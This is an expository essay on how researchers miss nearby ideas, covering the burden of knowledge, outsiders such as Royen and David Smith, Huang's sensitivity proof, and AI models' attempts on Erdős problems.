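Researchers may miss nearby ideas because they have no reason to look for them. Progress on factoring sped up after RSA gave mathematicians a reason to care about it. Seppo Linnainmaa described the algorithm behind backpropagation in 1970, but he had no interest in training neural networks.

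Dai similarly says that the reasoning in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* had guided his choice of problems for some time before he had an occasion to spell it out. The occasion was the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on AI safety. Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers to do this work, but the news made him feel bad and he couldn't explain why. The argument came to him one morning as he woke up, and he thinks his brain had been working on why the news bothered him. He realised that he wanted philosophers to work on the problems that decision-makers find hard to see.

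That is one person's recollection, and he cannot know what his brain was doing while he slept. Still, it plausibly describes how an idea can be close by and still go unstated. People who act sensibly on an intuition have little reason to turn it into an argument until the intuition conflicts with something else they believe.

The strongest evidence against this explanation is that Widrow and Hoff spent years looking for a way to train two layers. Having the right goal reduces the number of steps worth trying, but researchers still have to try the right step, and the goal doesn't help if they have already ruled that step out. Hindsight bias also makes a missing goal easy to identify afterwards, since it affects judgements about what people should have wanted as well as what they should have seen.

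The explanations are compatible, and most of the cases involve more than one. The premises for backpropagation were spread across several fields, and a widely shared belief led researchers away from it. The premises for Swanson's hypothesis were also scattered, and apparently nobody in either group of researchers was looking for a use for the other group's results. Nobody knows how much each explanation contributes in general, because historians mostly study nearby ideas that someone eventually found. Researchers might be missing the undiscovered ones for a different reason.

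### Looking for the gaps with a computer

If researchers leave predictable gaps, a program might be able to find them. In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried this for research on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They wanted research directions that make sense but that few people in the field would think of.

The researchers collected 7,339 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model summarised each paper in about two pages and split the summary into short, self-contained statements of a technique or insight, 39,028 in all. A clustering program grouped statements of similar ideas into 2,457 "idea atoms". About 42 percent of the statements fitted no group, and the researchers left them out of the next stage.

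The researchers then trained two small models. The first learned which atoms appear together in the same paper, and its score measures coherence, or how well a combination resembles real research. The second learned which atoms appear together in the same author's work, and its score measures what the researchers call cognitive availability, or how likely a typical researcher is to propose the combination. The researchers generated 10,000 candidates with the first model, ranked them separately by high coherence and low availability, and kept the 300 with the best combined ranking.

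There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose three atoms out of 2,457, so almost every combination is new. The difficulty is finding a worthwhile one. For comparison, the researchers gave the full list of atoms to two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked each 300 times for a novel and feasible combination. They also drew 300 combinations at random.

| Source of 300 combinations | Share of atoms used at least once | Most atoms shared with any one paper, on average |
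|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 31.0% | 1.01 |
| Artiles and colleagues' sampler | 28.9% | 1.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.7% | 1.17 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 8.1% | 1.11 |

The random result is almost exactly what the search model predicts. Three hundred combinations of three atoms make 900 choices, for which the search model gives 1 − e^(−900/2457), or 31 percent. The commercial models did far worse because they kept returning to the same few atoms. Claude used one of these, about treating reasoning as a graph of connected states, in a fifth of its combinations. Both models also favoured the idea of rewarding an AI system for each step of its reasoning, a popular subject at the time. When asked for novelty, they concentrated on fashionable areas, much as the chemists did. Newer models have since replaced these two and might behave differently.

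Artiles and colleagues also had a language model write up each combination as a research idea, and measured how much each write-up differed from the summary of the most similar existing paper. Their sampler's ideas were further from existing work than Gemini's. They were also further than Claude's, but by a margin the researchers call negligible.

The researchers did not test whether the ideas were good. They did not carry out the proposed projects or ask experts to rate them, and they list human evaluation as future work. One of the sampled ideas is to work out which parts of a language model's internal network perform a task, then delete whatever those parts don't need from the model's working memory. The idea sounds reasonable, but a language model wrote the description and would probably have made most combinations sound reasonable.

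The coherence result is also weaker than it looks. The sampler learned from the same papers that the researchers used to measure its coherence, so it was likely to do well. Sharing atoms with an existing paper shows that a combination resembles past research, but not that it would work. A valuable idea that joined three atoms nobody had put together before would get the lowest possible score.

The formula for combining the rankings can also select candidates that do well on only one of them. A candidate's score is 1/(60 + its coherence rank) plus 1/(60 + its unavailability rank), so the most coherent of the 10,000 candidates would make the final 300 even if it came last for unavailability. The 300 may therefore include sensible but ordinary candidates and unusual but incoherent ones, while the averages make the whole set look both sensible and unusual.

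Even a perfect measure of availability could not separate ideas that nobody has thought of from ideas that many people have considered and rejected, because both are missing from published papers. This is another reason for scientists to publish their failures. Otherwise, a program that looks for gaps in the literature will recommend some ideas that researchers have already rejected for good reason.

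The sampler can also only recombine atoms it already has, so it cannot propose a new concept. This limit would not have ruled out backpropagation for perceptrons, because gradient descent and continuous units had both been published by 1962. A program like this might have combined them, but someone would still have had to pick that idea out of 300 suggestions and spend a weekend programming it.

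## Does distance decide who makes a discovery?

The people closest to a new idea are usually those who already know what it depends on. As a field accumulates knowledge, it takes longer to learn, so fewer people get close enough to any given new idea to find it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this growing amount to learn the burden of knowledge. If the burden is as large as he thinks, researchers should make discoveries at older ages, in narrower specialities and more often with colleagues.

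### Longer training, narrower expertise, larger teams

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2008) argues from the premises that nobody is born knowing a field and that everyone learns at a limited rate. When there is more to learn, future inventors can study for longer or study a smaller part of the subject, but those who study a smaller part need colleagues who know the rest. In Jones's example, the microprocessor, Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

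In Jones's model, D is the amount of knowledge behind an area such as aircraft or drugs, and b is the share of it that one inventor learns. The effort needed to learn that share is E = (b × D)^ε, where ε is a positive constant, so b = E^(1/ε)/D. Putting an idea into practice takes all of the area's knowledge, so it needs a team of 1/b people, rounded up.

If ε is 1, D is 10 and each inventor spends 5 on education, each learns half of the subject, so a team needs two people to cover it. If D then doubles to 20 and each inventor spends 7.5, each knows more than their predecessors did but only three eighths of the subject, so a team needs three.

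The model also predicts that, at any given time, inventors in fields with more to learn should be more specialized and work in larger teams, but should not start inventing any later. This is because people choose a field partly by what they expect to earn in it. If a field takes more learning, fewer people enter, and those who do face less competition. This continues until inventors in every field can expect the same lifetime income, at which point the same amount of education is worthwhile in all of them.

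Jones checked these predictions against 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors through a website that collects public records.

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and teams grew in all 36 of the technological categories he examined.
- Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
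- Inventors working alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next.
- Teams averaged 2.91 people for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices, but in 31 of the 36 categories the average age at first patent was about 29.

To measure more directly how much knowledge lies behind a patent, Jones counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more of these predecessors had larger teams, and their inventors switched fields less. But their first-time inventors were at most 0.1 years older for each increase of one standard deviation in the count.

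Jones accepts that any single trend could have another cause, but these results are more persuasive together. Many things could keep people in education longer, but people who study longer should end up knowing more fields, unless each field has also grown. The inventors whose ages he found are not a random sample, and the rise in age doesn't appear among people who first patented after 35.

Jones's larger claim is that the burden of knowledge helps explain why productivity growth did not speed up as research spending rose. The forum post *Against the Burden of Knowledge* points out that this requires the burden to have increased over the same decades, so a large stock of knowledge is not enough. Jones thinks the burden did increase, but he allows that a scientific revolution could reduce it by simplifying what people have to learn, much as a good definition can shorten a proof.

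### Evidence from mathematics

Expensive equipment could explain why teams have grown in physics or drug research, but it is a poor explanation in pure mathematics, where most researchers need little equipment.

Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. They found significant increases in the average age at first publication in one of these journals, the number of co-authors, and the number of references in single-author articles. Looking at single-author articles is useful because a larger team might cite more work simply by having more members.

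Brendel's earlier dissertation, *Die Last des Wissens* (2018), gives some idea of the size of these changes. He found birth dates for 840 mathematicians who published their first article in his set of journals between the ages of 25 and 45. Those whose first article appeared in 1950 were 28.3 years old on average, compared with 35.4 in 2012 and 33.4 in 2013. The trend over the whole period is an increase of about one year per decade, somewhat steeper than the one Jones found for inventors.

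But 840 people over more than six decades is only about 13 a year, so the averages for single years are unreliable. The calendar year also explains only about a tenth of the variation in age. And age at first article in a leading journal is an imperfect measure of age at first discovery. If more people compete for the same pages, mathematicians may have to wait longer to publish there, even if they reach the edge of the field as early as before. Brendel suspects that this competition explains why age rises faster at the top economics journals than at economics journals in general.

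The fall of the Soviet Union provided a better test. Soviet mathematicians were world leaders in some subfields, but their government restricted their travel, publications abroad and contact with foreign colleagues. When these restrictions ended around 1990, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much more to learn in subfields where Soviet work was strong, such as partial differential equations, than in those where it was weak, such as abstract harmonic analysis.

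Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They classified subfields by the Soviet share of publications between 1984 and 1989. They then compared team sizes in papers published from 1970 to 2010 by mathematicians outside the Soviet Union, excluding any with a Soviet co-author.

| Subfields | Authors per paper, 20 years before 1990 | Authors per paper, 20 years after | Increase |
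|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Soviet contribution | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Weak Soviet contribution | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

After adjusting for other differences between the subfields, they estimated that teams grew 8 percent more where the Soviet contribution was strong. The gap did not begin to widen until shortly after 1990. Cheaper communication and changing customs about authorship should have affected both groups alike, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. Mathematicians in the subfields with more Soviet work also cited more of that work and became more specialised, as Jones's model predicts.

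The most serious rival explanation is that Soviet mathematicians emigrated and competed for jobs, which pushed others to collaborate to publish more. Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. In the published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), they also report the effect in other countries outside the United States. These findings make the rival explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because Japanese mathematicians still compete in a worldwide job market.

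The experiment is good evidence that people collaborate more when there is more to learn. It also suggests that having more to learn is a minor cause of the overall trend, because teams grew by 23 percent even where there was little Soviet work to absorb. Team size is also an indirect measure of who makes discoveries, because a mathematician who recruits a colleague to cover the Soviet literature may find the same theorem she would have found alone.

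### Predicting discoveries from what scientists know

A more direct test is to try to predict discoveries from the knowledge of the people who might make them. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans did this in *Accelerating Science with Human-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They tried to predict discoveries of materials with useful electrical properties (such as turning heat into electricity), new links between existing drugs and diseases, and treatments and vaccines for COVID-19.

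Earlier programs had made such predictions from the text of published papers. If papers describe two materials in similar terms, the second may share a property of the first. Sourati and Evans also took account of who wrote the papers. They built a network linking materials, properties and scientists that appear in the same paper, and had a program take random walks through it. Suppose no paper mentions both a material and a property, but one scientist has published on each. A walk can go from the property to the scientist and then to the material. The more scientists connect the two, the more often walks from the property reach the material, and the more likely the program rates it that someone will study them together.

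They gave the program only papers published before a certain date and compared its predictions with what scientists published later. Including information about who wrote each paper raised precision, the share of predictions that came true, by up to 400 percent compared with models that used only the content of the research. An increase of 400 percent would turn four correct predictions out of fifty into twenty. In a 2021 preprint of the same work, the gains were about 100 percent for energy materials, 43 percent for drugs and 260 percent for COVID-19 vaccine candidates. The improvement was greatest for subjects with few papers. The program could also predict which scientists would make the discoveries.

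This is strong evidence that distance matters, provided it is measured from what people already know. When two combinations of ideas look equally close in the literature, scientists are more likely to find the one where somebody already knows both ideas. When nobody does, the premises stay unconnected, as they did for fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

However, the program was predicting what scientists would publish. Scientists will test a widely known material sooner than an obscure one, even if the obscure one would work better. The results therefore show that scientists look near what they know, but not that the best discoveries are there.

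### Surprising results from distant fields

Feng Shi and James Evans studied the exceptions in *Surprising Combinations of Research Contents and Contexts* (2023). From tens of millions of papers and patents, they built a model of which subjects tend to appear together in a paper and which journals authors tend to cite together. They counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability.

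Surprising papers were more likely to be among the most-cited 10 percent. Shi and Evans found that these papers came most often from scientists in one field who solved a problem for readers in a distant one, rather than from people with unusually broad knowledge or teams that mix several disciplines.

This is compatible with the work of Sourati and Evans, though the two seem to conflict, because one result concerns distance from the readers and the other distance from the solution. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal is far from her readers, but she may be very close to the solution if it uses a method that physicists learn as students and biologists would have to learn first. For the same reason, control theorists had something close to backpropagation years before neural network researchers did.

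The finding covers only published work. A physicist who spends a year on a biological problem and gets nowhere usually leaves no paper for Shi and Evans to count. They can show that surprising papers do well, but not that a scientist who leaves her own field improves her chances. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value, since researchers may cite a surprising paper to dispute it.

### Royen and the Gaussian correlation inequality

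In 2014 Thomas Royen, a 67-year-old retired statistician in Germany, proved a conjecture that experts had failed to prove for decades. He had worked in the pharmaceutical industry and then taught at a small technical university in Bingen.

The conjecture, called the Gaussian correlation inequality, is about the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the distribution could describe where darts land around the centre of a board. The inequality says that if two shapes on the board have no dents and are symmetric about the centre, such as a circle and a rectangle, the probability that one dart hits both is at least the probability of hitting the first multiplied by the probability of hitting the second. Statisticians proposed special cases in the 1950s and the general version in 1972. Loren Pitt proved it in two dimensions in 1977, but nobody could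 extend his proof to higher dimensions.

Royen's proof has four main steps:

1. Any shape of this kind can be approximated by overlapping strips, each centred on the same point. It is therefore enough to take a list of Gaussian variables with mean zero, split it into two groups, and show that the probability that all of them lie between −1 and 1 is at least the product of the probabilities for the two groups.
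2. Multiply every correlation between the groups by a number t. When t is 0 the groups are independent, so the two sides are equal. When t is 1 the variables have their original correlations. The inequality follows if the probability never falls as t goes from 0 to 1.
3. Replace each variable by half its square, which only changes how one describes the event. The new variables have a multivariate gamma distribution, and an integral called the Laplace transform gives a simple formula for it.
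4. Differentiate that formula with respect to t. The rate of change of the probability turns out to be a sum of terms, none of which is negative.

In the simplest case, each group has one variable, which has a 68.3 percent chance of lying between −1 and 1. If the two variables are independent, the chance that both lie in that range is 46.6 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, they always have the same value, so the chance is 68.3 percent. Royen showed that the probability never falls as the groups go from independent to correlated, however many variables there are.

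Many people who had worked on the problem could have taken steps 1 and 2, but step 3 needed specialist knowledge. Royen had spent years on multivariate gamma distributions, so squaring the variables led him to distributions he knew well, while many others had been looking for a geometric argument. Natalie Wolchover reports in *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) that the idea came to him while he was brushing his teeth, and that experts thought any graduate student in statistics could follow the proof.

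Royen was an outsider in status more than in knowledge, but his status did affect how his proof was received. He typed it in Microsoft Word, which few mathematicians use for their papers, and published it in an obscure Indian journal. Donald Richards, a statistician who had worked on the problem for 30 years, saw at once that the proof was right, but most others didn't notice it. Bo'az Klartag, an expert in the field, received it with two other claimed proofs. He checked one of the others, found a mistake, and put the remaining two aside, including Royen's. The result became widely known only after Rafał Latała and Dariusz Matlak wrote out the argument for specialists at the end of 2015.

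### David Smith and the hat

David Smith, a retired print technician from Yorkshire, had much less formal training in the relevant mathematics. He enjoyed experimenting with shapes, and in November 2022 he found a thirteen-sided one now called "the hat".

Mathematicians had long wondered whether a single tile could cover an infinite plane, without gaps or overlaps, only in patterns that never repeat. A pattern repeats if you can slide it some distance so that it lands exactly on itself. In the 1960s, Robert Berger found the first set of tiles that forces a pattern not to repeat. The set had 20,426 shapes. Roger Penrose reduced the number to two in the 1970s. For about half a century after that, the only single tiles found were in disconnected pieces or needed extra rules for how to fit them together.

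Smith was using a program for exploring how shapes fit together. The hat consists of eight identical kites. The program couldn't fill the plane with it in a repeating pattern, but it also couldn't show that the hat was unable to fill the plane. Smith cut copies of the hat out of card, fitted them together by hand, and saw a pattern he didn't recognise. He wrote to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who studies tilings. Kaplan's software built much larger patches, which made it more plausible that the hat could fill the whole plane.

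No finite patch could settle the question, because the pattern might break down or start repeating further out. Joseph Myers, a software developer with a doctorate in mathematics, and Chaim Goodman-Strauss, a mathematician who works on tilings, joined them to find a proof. Smith, Myers and colleagues announced the result in March 2023 in *An Aperiodic Monotile*.

They gave two arguments. In the first, they showed that the hats in any tiling form clusters of four kinds, which combine into larger clusters that fit together in the same way, and that this repeats without end. There is only one way to group them at each level, so any slide that carried the pattern onto itself would have to carry clusters onto clusters at every level. This is impossible because some clusters are much too large for the slide to carry them onto other clusters. They used a computer to help check the many cases.

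The second argument began about a month after Smith found the hat, when he noticed another shape, the turtle, that behaved in the same way. Myers realised that both belong to a continuous family of shapes made by changing the edge lengths. The family ranges from a tile made of four equilateral triangles to one made of eight. If a tiling by hats repeated, it would turn into repeating tilings by both of these simpler tiles. Myers showed that one of these repeating patterns would have to be a copy of the other, enlarged by a factor of √2, which cannot happen on a grid of equilateral triangles.

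Smith found both shapes and suspected what was special about them, and people with specialist training proved it. His part required patience and a good eye more than advanced mathematics. Fewer than a thousand shapes can be made by joining eight of these kites edge to edge on their grid, so someone could have tested them all with a computer years earlier. But they would have needed a reason to choose kites and a way to recognise the hat when they saw it, which Smith had developed through years of practice.

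### Counting from the person

Neither case shows that outsiders are generally better placed to make discoveries, because people hear far more about outsiders who succeed than about those who fail. Suppose that 10,000 outsiders try a famous problem, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it, and that 100 specialists try it with a 1 in 200 chance each. On average, 1 outsider and 0.5 specialists will succeed. Someone who counted only the successes would conclude that outsiders do better, although each specialist was 50 times as likely to succeed. The three claimed proofs emailed to Klartag give a small glimpse of the failures. He had good reason to expect a stranger's proof to be wrong, which is partly why he missed the correct one.

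A few successes are enough to show that people can contribute an important idea to a field without having mastered it. The burden of knowledge is an average over many problems, some of which need much less preparation than others. In Jones's data, the inventors of amusement devices mostly worked alone or in pairs. The hat, too, came from a part of mathematics where a beginner can handle the shapes and see whether they fit together.

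A person's job title and discipline show only roughly how far they are from an idea. Royen's third step was shorter for him than for someone who had spent the same years on convex geometry. Smith was close enough to find the hat, but he couldn't prove it was aperiodic as Kaplan and Myers could, though they hadn't found the shape themselves.

If we measure distance from each person's own knowledge, we can explain any discovery afterwards. Once someone has succeeded, it is easy to pick out the part of their background that made the idea seem near, and hindsight bias makes that choice look obvious. Sourati and Evans avoided this problem by recording what scientists had published before the discoveries happened. A similar test for outsiders would have to include everyone who tried to solve the problem, but nobody has kept a list of those people for most famous problems.

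## How many open problems in mathematics turned out to have short solutions?

Thomas Royen's proof was simple enough for a graduate student to follow, although experts had looked for one for decades. Five years later Hao Huang, a mathematician at Emory University, found a similarly simple proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which computer scientists had been trying to prove for about thirty years. His proof, in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019), takes only about two pages of linear algebra.

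The conjecture is about Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. The sensitivity of such a function is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the result if flipped alone. Its block sensitivity is the largest number of separate groups of bits in any one input that would each change the result if the whole group were flipped. Block sensitivity is never smaller than sensitivity, because a group can be a single bit. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured that it is also at most some fixed power of the sensitivity. Theorists knew that block sensitivity goes up and down with several other measures of how hard a function is to compute, and wanted to know whether sensitivity does too. Before Huang's proof, the best upper limit on block sensitivity was exponential in the sensitivity.

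### The corners of a cube

Huang's proof is about the n-dimensional cube. Its corners are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and an edge joins two corners if their strings differ in exactly one bit. The strings with an even number of 1s make up half the corners, and no two of them share an edge. But Huang showed that any set of more than half the corners includes one that shares edges with at least √n others in the set. On an ordinary cube, for example, any five of the eight corners include one joined to at least two of the other four.

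This settles the conjecture because of a result that Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial published in 1992. They showed that the claim about the cube is equivalent to the claim that a Boolean function's sensitivity is at least the square root of its degree, which is the degree of the polynomial that represents it. Other researchers had shown that block sensitivity is at most the square of the degree, so block sensitivity is at most the fourth power of the sensitivity.

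The proof of the cube claim uses eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix if multiplying some non-zero vector by the matrix has the same effect as multiplying the vector by λ.

1. Let A₁ be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Build Aₙ from four blocks, with Aₙ₋₁ at the top left, −Aₙ₋₁ at the bottom right and the identity matrix I in the other two places. The non-zero entries of Aₙ mark the edges of the n-dimensional cube, some with 1 and some with −1.
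2. Square Aₙ. The minus sign makes the top-right and bottom-left blocks cancel, and the other two blocks both equal Aₙ₋₁² + I. Since A₁² = I, it follows by induction that Aₙ² = nI.
3. Every eigenvalue of Aₙ is therefore √n or −√n. The diagonal entries are all zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero, and exactly half of them, 2ⁿ⁻¹, are √n.
4. Keep only the rows and columns for the chosen corners, of which there are at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. By Cauchy's interlace theorem, deleting k rows and the matching columns leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at least the (k + 1)th largest of the original. Here k is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, so the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
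5. Take a vector that belongs to this eigenvalue, and the corner where its entry is largest in absolute value. Multiplying that entry by the eigenvalue gives a sum of neighbouring entries, each with a plus or minus sign. None of them is larger than the entry itself, so there must be at least √n of them.

The proof needs the minus signs. The square of the matrix counts two-step walks along the edges, and two such walks connect opposite corners of any square face. With Huang's signs, one walk counts as 1 and the other as −1, so they cancel. If every edge had the entry 1, the eigenvalues would be spread between −n and n, and step 4 would guarantee only an eigenvalue of 0 or 1.

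### How near was Huang's proof?

The facts about eigenvalues were standard, and specialists knew about Gotsman and Linial's translation. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, 2010) included the cube version in a survey of equivalent statements. In *A Note on a Communication Game*, Drucker (2017) tried to approach the problem through a two-player communication game, and another group independently had the same idea. So researchers were already working on the version that Huang would solve, but they lacked the matrix he used.

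In *The sensitivity conjecture, induced subgraphs of cubes, and Clifford algebras*, Mathews (2019) showed that Huang's proof fits naturally into an existing branch of algebra. In a Clifford algebra of the kind he used, there are n basic units that each square to 1, and swapping two different units changes the sign of their product. If you square the sum of the units, the cross terms cancel and leave n, as they do for Huang's matrix. Terence Tao also pointed out the connection. Someone who worked with Clifford algebras and had heard of the cube problem might have been one step from the solution.

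But both of them made the connection after reading Huang's proof, so hindsight may make that step look easier than it was. Huang thanks three colleagues for inspiring discussions "over the years", which suggests he spent much longer finding the two-page proof than writing it.

Huang's proof is short partly because he could cite a theorem of Gotsman and Linial in one sentence and use it as a lemma.

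### Trying every problem on a list

The sensitivity conjecture is well known partly because its solution was short, so it can't show how often old problems have short solutions. To find that out, someone has to choose a list of problems in advance, try them all and report the failures. Several groups have done this with AI systems, mostly using questions from the prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these questions on a website and marks each one as open or solved.

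Some Erdős problems listed as open had already been solved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using an OpenAI model to search the literature. They found published solutions to ten problems that the website tracking Erdős's problems didn't list as solved, and partial progress on ten more. Mathematicians had wasted effort on problems like these because Erdős's questions and other people's answers were scattered across so many publications.

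Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried 700 problems that the website listed as open. Google's model Gemini wrote solutions, and an automated check reduced them to 212 candidates. Human experts graded 200 of these:

| Grade | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not a meaningful answer to the problem | 50 |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 |

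The paper's abstract lists five of the 13 as apparently new and eight as already published, while its detailed results list four as new and nine as published. Either way, fewer than 1 percent of the 700 problems got a new solution. About two thirds of the graded answers were wrong even after the automated check.

Feng and colleagues concluded that these 13 problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data and nobody recognises the source.

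An obscure problem can be only a few steps from what mathematicians already know, as Problem 397 shows. GPT-5.2 Pro, another OpenAI model, solved several Erdős problems in January 2026, and Problem 397 seemed to be one of them. But according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it had already appeared in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The examiners evidently thought a gifted teenager could solve it in an exam. Problem 728 was still open, but it was minor and known methods were enough to solve it.

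In another project, George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-finding program on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean collection. The program settled nine statements from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count only four of the seven problems as unambiguously solved, because some of the statements were variants or parts of the original question.

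Tsoukalas and colleagues had more success with conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, settling 44 of about 500 (9 percent). But they had asked Gemini to choose conjectures that were interesting, suitable for automated proof and not famous. Adamczewski (2026) reports in *OEIS Open* that the encyclopedia gives no links or references for the sequences in 47 percent of these conjectures, and thinks most of the conjectures have probably received little attention.

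### Sixty-eight problems chosen for their difficulty

A short solution to an obscure problem may only mean that nobody had looked for one. For a harder test, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians had given most of them a lot of attention.

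The research organisation Epoch AI tested five AI models on this list (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

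Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. It solved five problems at least once, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of a success | Bloom's description of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Linear algebra |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Elementary induction |
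| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Elementary and reasonably short |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | Surprisingly short and elegant |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | The most difficult of the five |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open question Erdős asked. He posed it in 1931, when he was 18. It is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked whether the largest member of a set of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

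### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A much larger set of results followed in October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so OpenAI claimed progress on about 9 percent of them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

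The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the claims.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

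OpenAI also published Lean versions of many of the proofs, which give much better grounds for confidence and helped change the count for Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release.

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still have to understand the proof before they can say how close its idea was to what mathematicians already knew, and that may take a while. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays the mathematician Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who looked up the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal reviewer.

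### A short proof that specialists missed

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is the clearest case so far of a short solution to a problem that specialists had worked on. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that any graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices.

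No smaller number of edges would be enough in general. A graph made of separate clusters of k − 1 vertices, with an edge between every two vertices in the same cluster, has exactly (k − 2)n/2 edges, and no cluster is big enough to contain the tree. It is easy to prove that twice as many edges are enough. Mathematicians had wanted to remove that factor of two since 1962, and had done so in many special cases. A collection of Erdős's graph problems called the conjecture "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

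In Adamczewski and Bloom's summary, Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Put the vertices in some order and count the edges that join the first vertex to a later one. Do this for all n! possible orders and add up the results. Each edge counts whenever one of its two ends comes first, which happens in 2(n − 1)! orders. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!.
2. Choose one vertex of the tree as its root. Suppose a counted edge leads to the jth vertex in the order. Call the edge successful if the first j vertices contain a copy of the tree with its root at the first vertex. An induction shows that the total number of unsuccessful edges is at most (k − 2)n!, or an average of k − 2 per order.
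3. If the graph doesn't contain the tree, no edge is successful. So 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, which means that m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

The induction in step 2 is the hard part, but it is easy when the tree is a star, with k − 1 vertices all joined to a central root. In that case, an edge is successful once the order has reached k − 1 neighbours of the first vertex, so only the first k − 2 edges in each order can be unsuccessful.

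The proof needs no deep theorem, so lack of specialist knowledge doesn't explain why people missed it for 64 years. Neglect doesn't explain it either. Someone had to think of counting over all orders of the vertices and decide what to call a success, and there are a great many other things one might count. Astra found the proof in only one of three attempts.

The solution to Problem 126 may have been nearer still. The problem concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that this number grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000. Astra succeeded in all four attempts, and Bloom's first impression is that it found three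 different proofs. If there are several short proofs of a much stronger result than Erdős asked for, the problem was probably easier than its reputation.

### Solutions that needed more

The unit distance conjecture, also from Erdős, is harder to classify. It says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Specialists had written many papers on the problem, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove it and failed.

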